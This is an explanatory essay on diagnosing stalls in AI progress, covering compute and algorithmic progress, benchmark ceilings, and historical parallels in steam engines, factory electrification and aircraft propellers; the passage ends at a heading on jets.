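# Has the method run out, or the inputs? Diagnosing slowdowns in AI progress

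## Two causes of a stall that can look the same

AI systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more resources, such as more chips running for longer, more training data and more engineers. They also find better ways to use those resources, such as a new network design or training procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress at the frontier. It estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

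A stall is a marked fall in the rate at which a capability improves, whatever the cause. The technique may have reached its limit, or it may lack something it needs. The difference matters, but a chart of past progress often doesn't show which has happened.

A method is a technique, such as a training procedure, an engine design or a search algorithm. An input is anything the method uses or depends on, including computing power, data, energy, tools, skilled labour and suitable buildings. A technology is at a method limit when more of every available input would bring little further gain unless the method changes. It is at an input limit when the same method would bring further gains if one or more inputs were more plentiful or better. People are also often misled by a measurement ceiling, where progress appears to stall because the test can no longer register improvement.

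Someone learning to type can run into all of these. Her progress stalls when her speed goes from rising by ten words a minute each month to rising by one. If she practises for ten minutes a day, and an hour a day would make her speed climb quickly again, she has an input limit, and the scarce input is practice. If she types with two fingers and more practice would no longer make her faster, she has a method limit and will have to learn to use the other eight. If her typing program never displays a speed above sixty words a minute, the flat line on her chart reflects a measurement ceiling, and she may still be getting faster every week.

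Her chart looks the same in each case, but the forecasts differ. An input limit lifts when supply grows, often on a schedule that an outsider can estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. A forecaster who blames a stall on a chip shortage can use figures like that to estimate roughly when it will end. A method limit lifts when someone invents a better method, and there is no such schedule for inventions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the trend in model capabilities from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly undershot the following year's capabilities, probably because reasoning models arrived. These are language models further trained by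 reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose that date as the worst moment for such a forecast, but a count of chips on order still would not have predicted when the change would come.

### A formula and a worked example

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a compact way to see how the two limits can produce one curve. Their model amounts to

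capability = (A × C)^g

where C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and g is the elasticity. A works as a multiplier on compute. If a better recipe doubles A, the developer gets the result that twice the compute would have bought under the old recipe, which is why people in the field call A × C "effective compute".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output from a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. For AI, this is the percentage gain in capability from one per cent more compute, with the method held fixed. If this elasticity, g, is 0.5, one per cent more compute raises capability by about half a per cent, and four times the compute doubles capability, since 4^0.5 = 2.

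Exponents become multiplication once growth is in doublings per year, and products become sums:

growth of capability = g × (growth of A + growth of C)

Suppose compute grows by 2 doublings a year (fourfold), algorithms improve by 1.5 doublings a year (a little under threefold), and g is 0.5. Capability then grows by 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 doublings a year. If that growth halves to 0.875, the cause could be that g fell to 0.25 while compute and algorithms kept growing at the same rates, or that g stayed at 0.5 while the combined growth of compute and algorithms fell from 3.5 doublings a year to 1.75.

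| | Compute, doublings a year | Algorithms, doublings a year | g | Capability, doublings a year | Gain from four times the compute, algorithms fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2-fold |
| Returns have fallen | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | about 1.4-fold |
| Supply has slowed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 2-fold |

The last two rows can't be told apart from the capability column alone, but they differ in the final column. Training a model with four times the compute and the same algorithms doubles capability if limited supply caused the stall, but raises it only about 1.4-fold if returns have fallen.

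In the bottom row, algorithmic progress slows along with compute. This is the more likely pattern, because researchers need compute to test ideas, so a shortage tends to slow algorithmic progress too. The middle row describes a fairly mild case. At a hard method limit, g would be close to zero, and the fourfold scale-up would bring almost no improvement.

Whitfill and colleagues did something close to this scale-up with existing models. They compared training compute with performance in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on straight lines with similar slopes across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the slope gives an elasticity of about 0.454.

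The lines flattened a little at the top, though, as they might if the method were reaching its limit. Whitfill and colleagues suggest another reason. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had more compute but no more data. When the researchers corrected for this, a straight line fitted better, and the share of variance it explained rose from 0.906 to 0.949. Some flattening remained, and they do not regard two model families as decisive evidence.

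The episode is a reason not to assume that a falling elasticity means a method has run out. The elasticity of one input depends on how much there is of the others. Economists call inputs complements when each is worth little without the other, like flour and yeast in making bread. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running models as separate possible bottlenecks of this sort. Adding compute to a process that lacks data will show a low g, but the cause is the shortage of data rather than the method.

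### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Outsiders can estimate training compute from chips, time and money. They can't measure algorithmic progress as directly, so researchers infer it from the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability. If last year's training method took 300 units of compute to reach some score and this year's takes 100, algorithms have improved threefold by this measure.

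One approach is to fix a level of performance and measure how much less compute it takes to reach over time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text, covering 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: around 5 to 14 months). This equals 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year, the figure in the worked example.

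The example's other numbers are also near published ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth in compute budgets of 4.1-fold a year, or about 2 doublings. With that growth and an elasticity of 0.454 in the formula, capability should grow by about 1.6 doublings a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI, gives a doubling time of 218 days, or 1.7 doublings a year. The match is encouraging, but every term in the sum has wide error bars.

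A second approach works backwards from the formula. Ho and colleagues (2025) first use families of models that share a training recipe to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They then estimate how much compute alone would have contributed at the frontier and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues do a similar subtraction with time horizons and get about 3.5-fold, with a confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

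The weak point of the subtraction is the estimate of g. If it is too low, the subtraction attributes too little of the progress to compute and too much to algorithms. For the three Llama generations that Ho and colleagues studied, the resulting rates of algorithmic progress were 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. The researchers distrust the 20-fold figure but have not found a good reason to discard it.

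Other estimates vary more widely. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line through the models that successively reached it with the least compute, then takes a weighted average of the slopes. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while algorithmic improvements that developers shared contributed a factor of 7.5. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, which undermines any method that assumes a single state of the art. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best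 guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

That spread makes diagnosis much harder. A slowdown in algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 2-fold a year would matter greatly to a forecast, but it would be hidden within these error bars. Epoch AI also argues that much of what researchers record as algorithmic progress, and so count in A, may come from better training data. If so, a stall in A could itself be a shortage of good data, which is an input, misclassified as a slowdown in methods.

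### Why the two limits get tangled

The formula treats algorithms and compute as separate factors, and in practice each changes what the other is worth.

A developer short of an input such as chips can sometimes get past the limit by changing its method. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and used about 3% of its training compute. Someone still had to train BERT, so the saving helps followers more than pioneers.

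A plentiful input can also make a neglected method work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. Epoch AI reports that in a small training run of 10^15 operations, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to do equally well. At thirty times that scale, the advantage was 26-fold. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, it would exceed 20,000-fold, though none of the experiments went past 10^18. On the same extrapolation, 88% of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose value grows with scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against training data.

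A laboratory with a small budget would have seen only a small part of the Transformer's advantage. If it had concluded from its own experiments that Transformers were only somewhat better, it would have badly underestimated the method, even though it had read those experiments correctly. So a verdict of "method limit" always depends on the scale at which people tried the alternatives, even if nobody states that scale.

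### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence can help to tell the explanations apart while a stall is under way.

1. Add the suspected input and keep the method fixed. If capability responds as strongly as it used to, the input was short; if it barely moves, either the method is near its limit or the real shortage lies elsewhere.
2. Change the method and keep the inputs fixed. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.
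3. Check whether the inputs really slowed, and whether they slowed before the capability did. A forecaster who blamed a stall at Anthropic or OpenAI on compute in late 2026 would have to explain Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which shows their compute spending growing fourfold and threefold a year.
4. Measure the distance to a theoretical bound, and list the assumptions behind the bound. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of kernels, the low-level routines that do a chip's arithmetic: if they run at 50% efficiency they can improve at most twofold, but the cap says nothing about a design that needs less arithmetic.
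5. Check the yardstick, by repeating the measurement on a harder or wider test.

### What the yardsticks can register

AI progress is mostly measured in three ways. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A combined index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

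Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and as a score nears 100%, its growth has to slow however fast the models are improving. Designers can delay this only by giving up precision. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences within a narrow range of ability, while a thousand of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range but measure less precisely at each point.

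Time horizons have no maximum score, but measuring them requires a supply of long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR gives chatbots and agents software tasks that it has timed skilled people doing, then fits a curve to find the task length at which they succeed half the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates below 16 hours had also become imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded in November with an update that adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

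The Epoch index tackles saturation by overlap. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that ties them together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, a computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes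 together, and harder benchmarks can still measure progress after older ones saturate. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports that the index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth on the index and exponential growth in time horizon are much the same finding.

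Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that none of these scales has steps of equal size. A stall is a claim about the rate of progress, and that rate means little unless each unit stands for the same amount of improvement. The assumed form of the index's equation determines the size of its steps, and benchmark designers keep choosing tests that separate the current models, so the scale depends partly on the models it measures. Lewis accepts that the scales put models in roughly the right order, but doubts that they can show how much better one model is than another.

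There is evidence for the objection in the case of time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models that improved steadily would move quickly through the first range and then appear to stall in the second, and fitting the formula would show a drop in g.

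The spacing of a test's scale affects estimates of algorithmic progress less than estimates of elasticity. To establish that a new recipe matches an old model with a third of the compute, researchers only have to show that the two perform equally well on the test, and that comparison doesn't depend on the spacing.

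## Steam engines and factory electric motors: progress that waited for tools and buildings

Steam engineers measured an engine's duty, the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot by burning one bushel of coal. Duty avoids the saturation and uneven spacing that trouble AI benchmarks, because a duty of ten million means exactly twice the work of five million and the scale has no maximum. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, points out one flaw. A bushel is a volume, and a bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds while a bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed 94, so Cornish figures look about 12 per cent better than they should. This error is small compared with the overall gain in duty, which was more than twentyfold between 1769 and 1845. Duty had barely changed in the half-century before 1769.

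### Newcomen's engine and its cold cylinder

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built the first successful steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Pump rods hung down the mine from one end of a pivoting beam, and a piston hung by a chain from the other end, inside a vertical cylinder with an open top. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam, at no more than atmospheric pressure, filled the space beneath it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water condensed what was in the cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, lifting the rods.

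In this engine the atmosphere pushed the piston, not the steam. Atmospheric pressure is fixed, so the obvious way to get more power was a bigger piston. Doubling the power took a cylinder about 40 per cent wider. From the 1710s to the 1770s builders made larger and larger cylinders, in cast iron instead of brass, up to the size that foundries could cast, bore and transport. The engines became much more powerful but burned correspondingly more coal.

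The cold jet wasted heat because it cooled the cylinder along with the steam. On the next stroke, fresh steam had to reheat the cylinder walls, and much of it condensed on them before it could fill the cylinder. Collieries could tolerate this waste because they had cheap coal, but in Cornwall coal arrived by sea and was a serious expense. In *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine*, the engineer William Pole put the coal bill of a large engine at £3,000 a year, enough to cancel the profit at many mines.

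Pole judged that the engine of about 1720 was "very nearly as perfect" as any built before John Smeaton's improvements half a century later. But Pole also found that improvers in those decades had worked only on the boiler, and that nobody seemed to have thought of improving the engine. The fifty flat years are therefore weak evidence that the method had reached its limit, though they would have been strong evidence if people had tried hard to improve it.

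### Smeaton tunes the engine

Smeaton, the leading civil engineer of the day, designed an engine for a London water company in 1767. According to the Science Museum Group's *Atmospheric Engine by John Smeaton, 1772*, it performed poorly in a test in 1769, which led him to begin a long series of trials. Also in 1769, he calculated the duty of fifteen engines around Newcastle and found an average of 5.59 million.

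Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his house in Yorkshire and changed one component at a time until he found the best proportions. He used the results to draw up a table giving the right cylinder, stroke and pipes for an engine of any power. The engine he designed from this table for Long Benton colliery in 1772 reached 9.45 million. Pole could find nothing new in the machine itself; the whole gain came from better proportions.

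The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Long Benton did 69 per cent better than the average Newcastle engine, but Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, puts it only 25 per cent above the best earlier atmospheric engine. So roughly half of the apparent progress was catching up with the best earlier engine. The rest was a real advance, and it soon ran out. Smeaton promised 10.6 million for an engine at Cronstadt, and his improved engines as a group achieved between 7 and 10 million.

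### Watt's condenser and the cylinder nobody could bore

James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, met the same problem while repairing a small model of a Newcomen engine. He too began by tuning. He tried a cylinder made of wood, which holds less heat than metal, and adjusted the jet to supply just enough water to condense the steam. He found that adjusting the jet could reduce either the loss of power or the waste of fuel, but not both. If he kept the cylinder hot, some of the injected water boiled, because water boils at a lower temperature in a partial vacuum, and the vapour spoiled the vacuum and reduced the engine's power. If he let the cylinder cool, the engine kept its power but wasted fuel.

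In May 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam outside the cylinder. He connected the cylinder through a valve to a second vessel, which he kept cold so that the cylinder could stay hot. A pump removed air and water from this condenser. He also closed the top of the cylinder so that steam, instead of the atmosphere, pressed on the piston. The Science Museum Group's *Watt's second separate condenser, 1765* describes a surviving small model that Watt made that year. The first full-size engines did not run until 1776.

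Much of the delay came from the cylinder. Newcomen's engine worked with a rough one because a leather disc on the piston, covered with a layer of water, sealed the gaps well enough. In Watt's engine, the water would have evaporated from the hot piston and carried off some of the heat his design saved, so the rough cylinders that had served for sixty years were of little or no use to him. Momentous Britain's *James Watt* describes five years of failed attempts to get pistons and cylinders made precisely enough. Watt's partner, John Roebuck, gave him the use of the Carron ironworks, but even its boring mill, built to Smeaton's design and in use since 1769, was not accurate enough.

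The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in 1774 with a machine based on his technique for boring cannon. He ran a stiff bar through the cylinder, supported it at both ends, and moved the cutter along it. Earlier cutters hung from one end of a shaft and tended to sag or follow the irregularities of the casting.

Wilkinson's machine usually gets the credit for the success of Watt's engine, but Watt was also short of money, and Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773. The economist F. M. Scherer, whom Nuvolari quotes, also points out that a few Watt engines ran without Wilkinson's cylinders. Watt could have kept Newcomen's water seal, lost some heat and still beaten Smeaton's engines. Scherer concludes that Watt needed the machine to succeed as much as he did, but could have had a moderate success without it. This seems right. The shortage made the new method much less valuable but not worthless,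 as many input limits do.

Smeaton distrusted the reports of Watt's results, so in about 1778 he tested two of Watt's engines himself. The one at Birmingham had a duty of about 18 million, and the one at Hull about 18.5 million. According to Pole, Smeaton concluded that Watt's engines did double the duty of his own.

A rival design shows that Newcomen's method had run out because it condensed steam in the working part of the cylinder. In 1787 William Symington patented an engine that still used atmospheric pressure but condensed the steam beneath a second, loose piston at the bottom of the cylinder, so the upper part stayed hot. In trials in 1791, two of these engines reached duties of 16.6 and 17.1 million, against 20.5 and 22.2 million for two of Watt's. Atmospheric pressure could evidently take an engine well past Smeaton's ten million.

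### What an observer could have known in 1770

Smeaton and Watt met beside the Monkland Canal in 1770. According to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Smeaton vs Watt*, Smeaton already knew about Watt's patent, and Watt's full-scale prototype was progressing painfully slowly. Both engine designs would have appeared stalled at the time. The atmospheric engine had hardly improved in fifty years, and the condenser engine still did not work at full size five years after its invention.

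In 1770, the record of duty could not show whether the atmospheric engine was near its limit, because Smeaton had only just begun the first serious attempt to improve it. His trials were the right experiment. If careful tuning of every part brings one gain of about a quarter and then very little, the method is probably near its limit. But that result came a few years later. Watt's explanation of the waste was better evidence at the time, because it showed why tuning would have to fail, since any setting that saved fuel reduced power.

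Watt's small model worked but his large engine leaked, though both used the same principle. Craftsmen could make a small cylinder accurately, but no foundry could yet do so for a large one, so the contrast suggested that the tools were at fault. It didn't prove this, because size changes other things too. In 1728 Marten Triewald, who had put up several Newcomen engines in north-east England, built one with an unusually large 36-inch cylinder at the Dannemora mines in Sweden. It broke down constantly, and its owners dismantled it in 1734. Nuvolari, following the historian Svante Lindqvist, attributes the trouble to bad proportions. Before blaming the boring of Watt's cylinder, someone had to measure its width at several heights and see whether steam escaped past the piston, and both checks were possible in 1770.

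Even an observer who diagnosed the problem correctly could not have predicted when it would be solved. The missing input was a machine that nobody had invented yet, so there was no growth trend to extend, unlike with the supply of AI chips. The machine came from gun-making, so a forecaster who followed only engine builders would have missed it.

### From Watt to the Cornish engines

Watt thought he had found the perfect engine. As Nuvolari describes it, the engine would use exactly one cylinderful of steam at atmospheric pressure for each stroke and condense it in a perfect vacuum. A pound of such steam fills about 27 cubic feet, and pushing a piston through that volume against a vacuum does about 57,000 foot-pounds of work, which is the theoretical limit for this engine. By the 1840s, a Cornish engine reportedly got 156,556 foot-pounds from each pound of steam.

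Watt's calculation was correct for the engine he had in mind, but Cornish engineers exceeded his figure by using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand. They admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, sometimes as little as a tenth, then shut the valve and let the steam push the piston the rest of the way as its pressure fell. Watt had suggested expansion himself in 1769, but it gains little at low pressure, and he feared that higher pressure would make boilers explode. His patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered every engine with a separate condenser and every engine that steam pushed, so competitors could not easily explore the idea either. The patent may therefore have caused some of the slow progress of the 1790s.

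After Watt's patent expired, Richard Trevithick and others began using high-pressure steam. Trevithick designed a stronger boiler, with the fire in a tube running through the water, and in 1812 he built the first of what became known as Cornish engines. It was essentially Watt's pumping engine run on high-pressure steam.

| Date | Engine | Duty, millions | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average of fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle | 5.59 | |
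| 1772 | Smeaton's engine for Long Benton | 9.45 | Proportions |
| about 1778 | Watt's engine at Birmingham | 18 | Separate condenser, accurate cylinder |
| late 18th century | Watt's pumping engine in its settled form | 26 | Refinements |
| by 1824 | Best Cornish engines | 65 | High pressure and expansion |
| 1840 | Taylor's engine at the United Mines, over several months | 98 | Further refinements |
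| 1845 (reported) | Fowey Consols mine, in a trial | 125 | Further refinements |

The table mixes averages, results from everyday use and special trials, so it overstates how much ordinary engines improved. A good Cornish engine of the 1840s averaged about 55 million.

### Carnot's ceiling

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general limit on how much work an engine can get from heat. He argued that an engine gets work from heat falling from a high temperature to a low one, much as a waterwheel gets work from falling water. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If another engine got more work from the same fall of heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the hot body, and have work left over. Repeating this would produce endless work without fuel,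 which is impossible. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished, which is wrong, but the ceiling survives the correction. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

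with both temperatures measured from absolute zero.

*Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, the English edition of Carnot's book, contains two estimates, by Carnot and Kelvin, of how far real engines were from their theoretical limit. Carnot assumed that burning coal reaches at least 1,000°C and that cooling water can be as cold as 0°C. On those assumptions, a kilogram of coal should be able to raise 3,920 cubic metres of water by one metre. The best Cornish engines raised 195, or one-twentieth as much.

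The other estimate came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who revived Carnot's neglected theory in the 1840s. He based it on the temperatures inside the engine, about 140°C in the boiler and 30°C in the condenser. He calculated that the Fowey Consols engine reached 57.5 per cent of what was possible, the United Mines engine 45 per cent, and an average good Cornish engine about 25 per cent. Thomson was still using the old theory of heat. Under the modern formula, an engine working between those temperatures can turn at most about 27 per cent of the heat supplied into work, and the Fowey Consols engine reached roughly two-thirds of that limit.

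Fowey Consols was therefore more than halfway to one ceiling and, on Carnot's reckoning, still at less than a tenth of the other. The ceilings differ in how hot the steam could be. Hotter steam is also at a higher pressure, and Carnot named the strength of the vessels as a main obstacle. An engineer comparing the two ceilings could have worked out that refining the engine at 140°C would bring at most a modest further gain, and that stronger boilers would raise the limit. In 1844, William Fairbairn and a colleague patented a boiler that could withstand 300 pounds per square inch, when Cornish engines commonly ran at about 40.

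Almost nobody did the exercise at the time. Practical engineers thought of the engine as a machine driven by pressure, and Carnot's book went nearly unnoticed until Émile Clapeyron took it up in 1834. Twentieth-century forecasters used physical limits much sooner, for aircraft and chip-making.

### When the best engines improve and the rest do not

Cornwall's steam engines were far more fuel-efficient than those elsewhere. By Thomson's figures, an average Cornish engine of the 1840s did about 585,000 foot-pounds of work for each pound of coal, and a common Lancashire engine about 165,000. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, found that Lancashire mill owners went on preferring Watt's low-pressure design even though the fuel savings of the high-pressure engine had been widely discussed from the start.

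The average British steam engine barely improved in those decades, while the best engines improved rapidly. The average stalled because users had not yet adopted the better engines or rearranged their work to benefit from them. Neither a better engine nor more inputs to engine design would have ended the stall.

Factory electrification in the United States is the best-known case of this kind. The electric motor improved quickly. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), motors before 1885 usually delivered less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague introduced reliable motors of more than one horsepower. Ten years later a single motor in a Connecticut textile mill was driving 1,200 looms, which took about 155 horsepower.

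Factories were slow to adopt electric motors. The first motor drove factory machinery in 1883. In 1889 motors supplied just over 15,000 of American manufacturing's 5.8 million horsepower, about a quarter of one per cent. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts the electric share of factory power at 10 per cent in 1900 and 80 per cent in 1930. Devine's figures agree closely. Steam still provided around 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century, electricity had overtaken it by 1920, and motors provided 78 per cent by 1929.

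### From shafts to wires

The productivity gains took longer still. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts overhead turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Workers spent much time oiling the shafts and tightening thousands of feet of belt.

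The first factory motors changed none of this. At the Connecticut mill, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced and turned the same shafts. They let the owners use cheap water power from a few miles away, but the work on the floor above stayed the same.

In the next arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. This cut friction and let a factory run one group while the others stood idle. Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes the same three stages.

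With unit drive, the last stage, managers no longer had to position machines to suit the shafts and could arrange them in the order of the work. Factories no longer needed several heavily reinforced floors to carry the machinery and keep it close to the engine, so manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey ones. But they had to rebuild to get these savings, and many were not ready to. Some older plants were still turning line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

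Productivity growth sped up after the rebuilding. On Devine's figures, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by about 28 per cent in the twenty years from 1899 to 1919, and by 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in a decade. The combined productivity of labour and capital grew by less than one per cent a year for some thirty years, then by more than five per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

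### Paul David's account and the objections to it

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this history famous in a short 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". He wanted to explain why companies' heavy spending on computers in the 1970s and 1980s had done so little for national productivity figures, a puzzle known as the Solow paradox after the economist Robert Solow. Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* summarizes his answer as an analogy with electricity, which had also seemed to do little for productivity for decades because users had to learn what it was good for and invest in new ways of working before productivity rose.

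David attributed the delay largely to old factories. A manufacturer with a sound building and working shafts had little reason to scrap them for a better layout, so electrification had to wait for old plants to wear out and for new industries to build from scratch. Architects and engineers also needed experience designing the new kind of factory. David dated the effect on productivity to the early 1920s, when a little more than half of factory drive was electric, about forty years after the first central power station opened. Comparing industries, he estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

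One rival explanation of the delay is price. *How They Won the Market*, a history of the competition between electric motors and steam engines, argues that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs and had to offer something that steam could not easily do. Devine's evidence from the 1890s supports this. The engineer Louis Bell told an audience in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, while large plants did better with their own steam engines. A forecaster could have tracked the price of current if cheap current was the main missing input, or how quickly owners replaced their factories if buildings were the main obstacle. National totals cannot easily separate the two causes, since cheaper current also made rebuilding worthwhile.

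The size of the effect is also hard to establish from national totals, because other things changed in the 1920s. For example, labour became more expensive after mass immigration ended, which gave employers a separate reason to use fewer workers. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which supports David's view by suggesting a common cause, but does not show that the cause was electricity. Damron collected records of individual North Carolina manufacturers for 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This is better evidence that electric power helped the factories that adopted it, but it comes from one state, and one factory's gain over its neighbours does not show how much of the national surge came from electricity.

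Other sceptics accepted the history but rejected the parallel, arguing that the spread of computers has little in common with the spread of electric power. David replied that any technology with so many uses is likely to bring a long and costly transition, along with benefits that don't show up in the statistics at first. His second point adds a measurement problem to the problem of slow adoption. A factory owner in 1910 could have checked for slow adoption directly by comparing a plant built around motors from the start with one that had only swapped its steam engine for a motor.

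## Aircraft propellers and optical lithography: two limits forecast from physics

Carnot published his limit on the efficiency of heat engines when steam engines were more than a century old, and engine builders ignored it. In two twentieth-century industries, engineers used physics to forecast a limit while the technology was still improving quickly, and acted on the forecast. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few aircraft engineers concluded that planes with piston engines and propellers could not keep getting faster, and they were largely right. In the late 1970s, experts in chip-making concluded that light could not print circuit features smaller than about 1.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). By 2016, manufacturers were using light to make features more than a hundred times smaller.

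### Why propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound

A propeller blade is a small wing that pushes air backwards. Its tip moves faster than the aircraft, because it travels forward and in a circle at once. The two motions are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives

(tip speed)² = (aircraft speed)² + (speed of the tip around its circle)²

Air also speeds up as it flows over the blade's curved surface, so part of the flow passes the speed of sound before the blade does. A shock wave then forms, the flow behind it can break away from the surface, and the blade loses lift while its drag rises sharply. Engineers called this the compressibility burble. In *Tests of Airfoils Designed to Delay the Compressibility Burble*, John Stack of NACA, the American aeronautics agency that later became NASA, describes a definite critical speed at which the burble starts and calls it originally a propeller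 problem. *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces* describes how he and his NACA colleagues photographed the flow over a wing section while measuring the pressure at 54 points on it.

NACA's wind tunnel for full-size propellers ran at low airspeeds, so engineers tested for the effect by spinning the propellers fast. *The High-Speed Frontier*, a history by John Becker, who worked on the programme, reports that efficiency consistently began to fall when the tips reached about Mach 0.9, or nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

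In the cold air where jets now cruise, sound travels at about 660 mph, so Mach 0.9 is about 594 mph. On an aircraft flying there at 450 mph, the propeller's blade tips can circle at about 390 mph before their total speed reaches Mach 0.9. At 550 mph they can circle at only about 220 mph, and at 594 mph they cannot turn at all without exceeding Mach 0.9. Designers can turn the propeller more slowly and set the blades at a steeper angle, so that each turn carries the aircraft further. But the force on a very steep blade points mostly around the circle instead of forward, and efficiency falls again.

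### Jets before the stall

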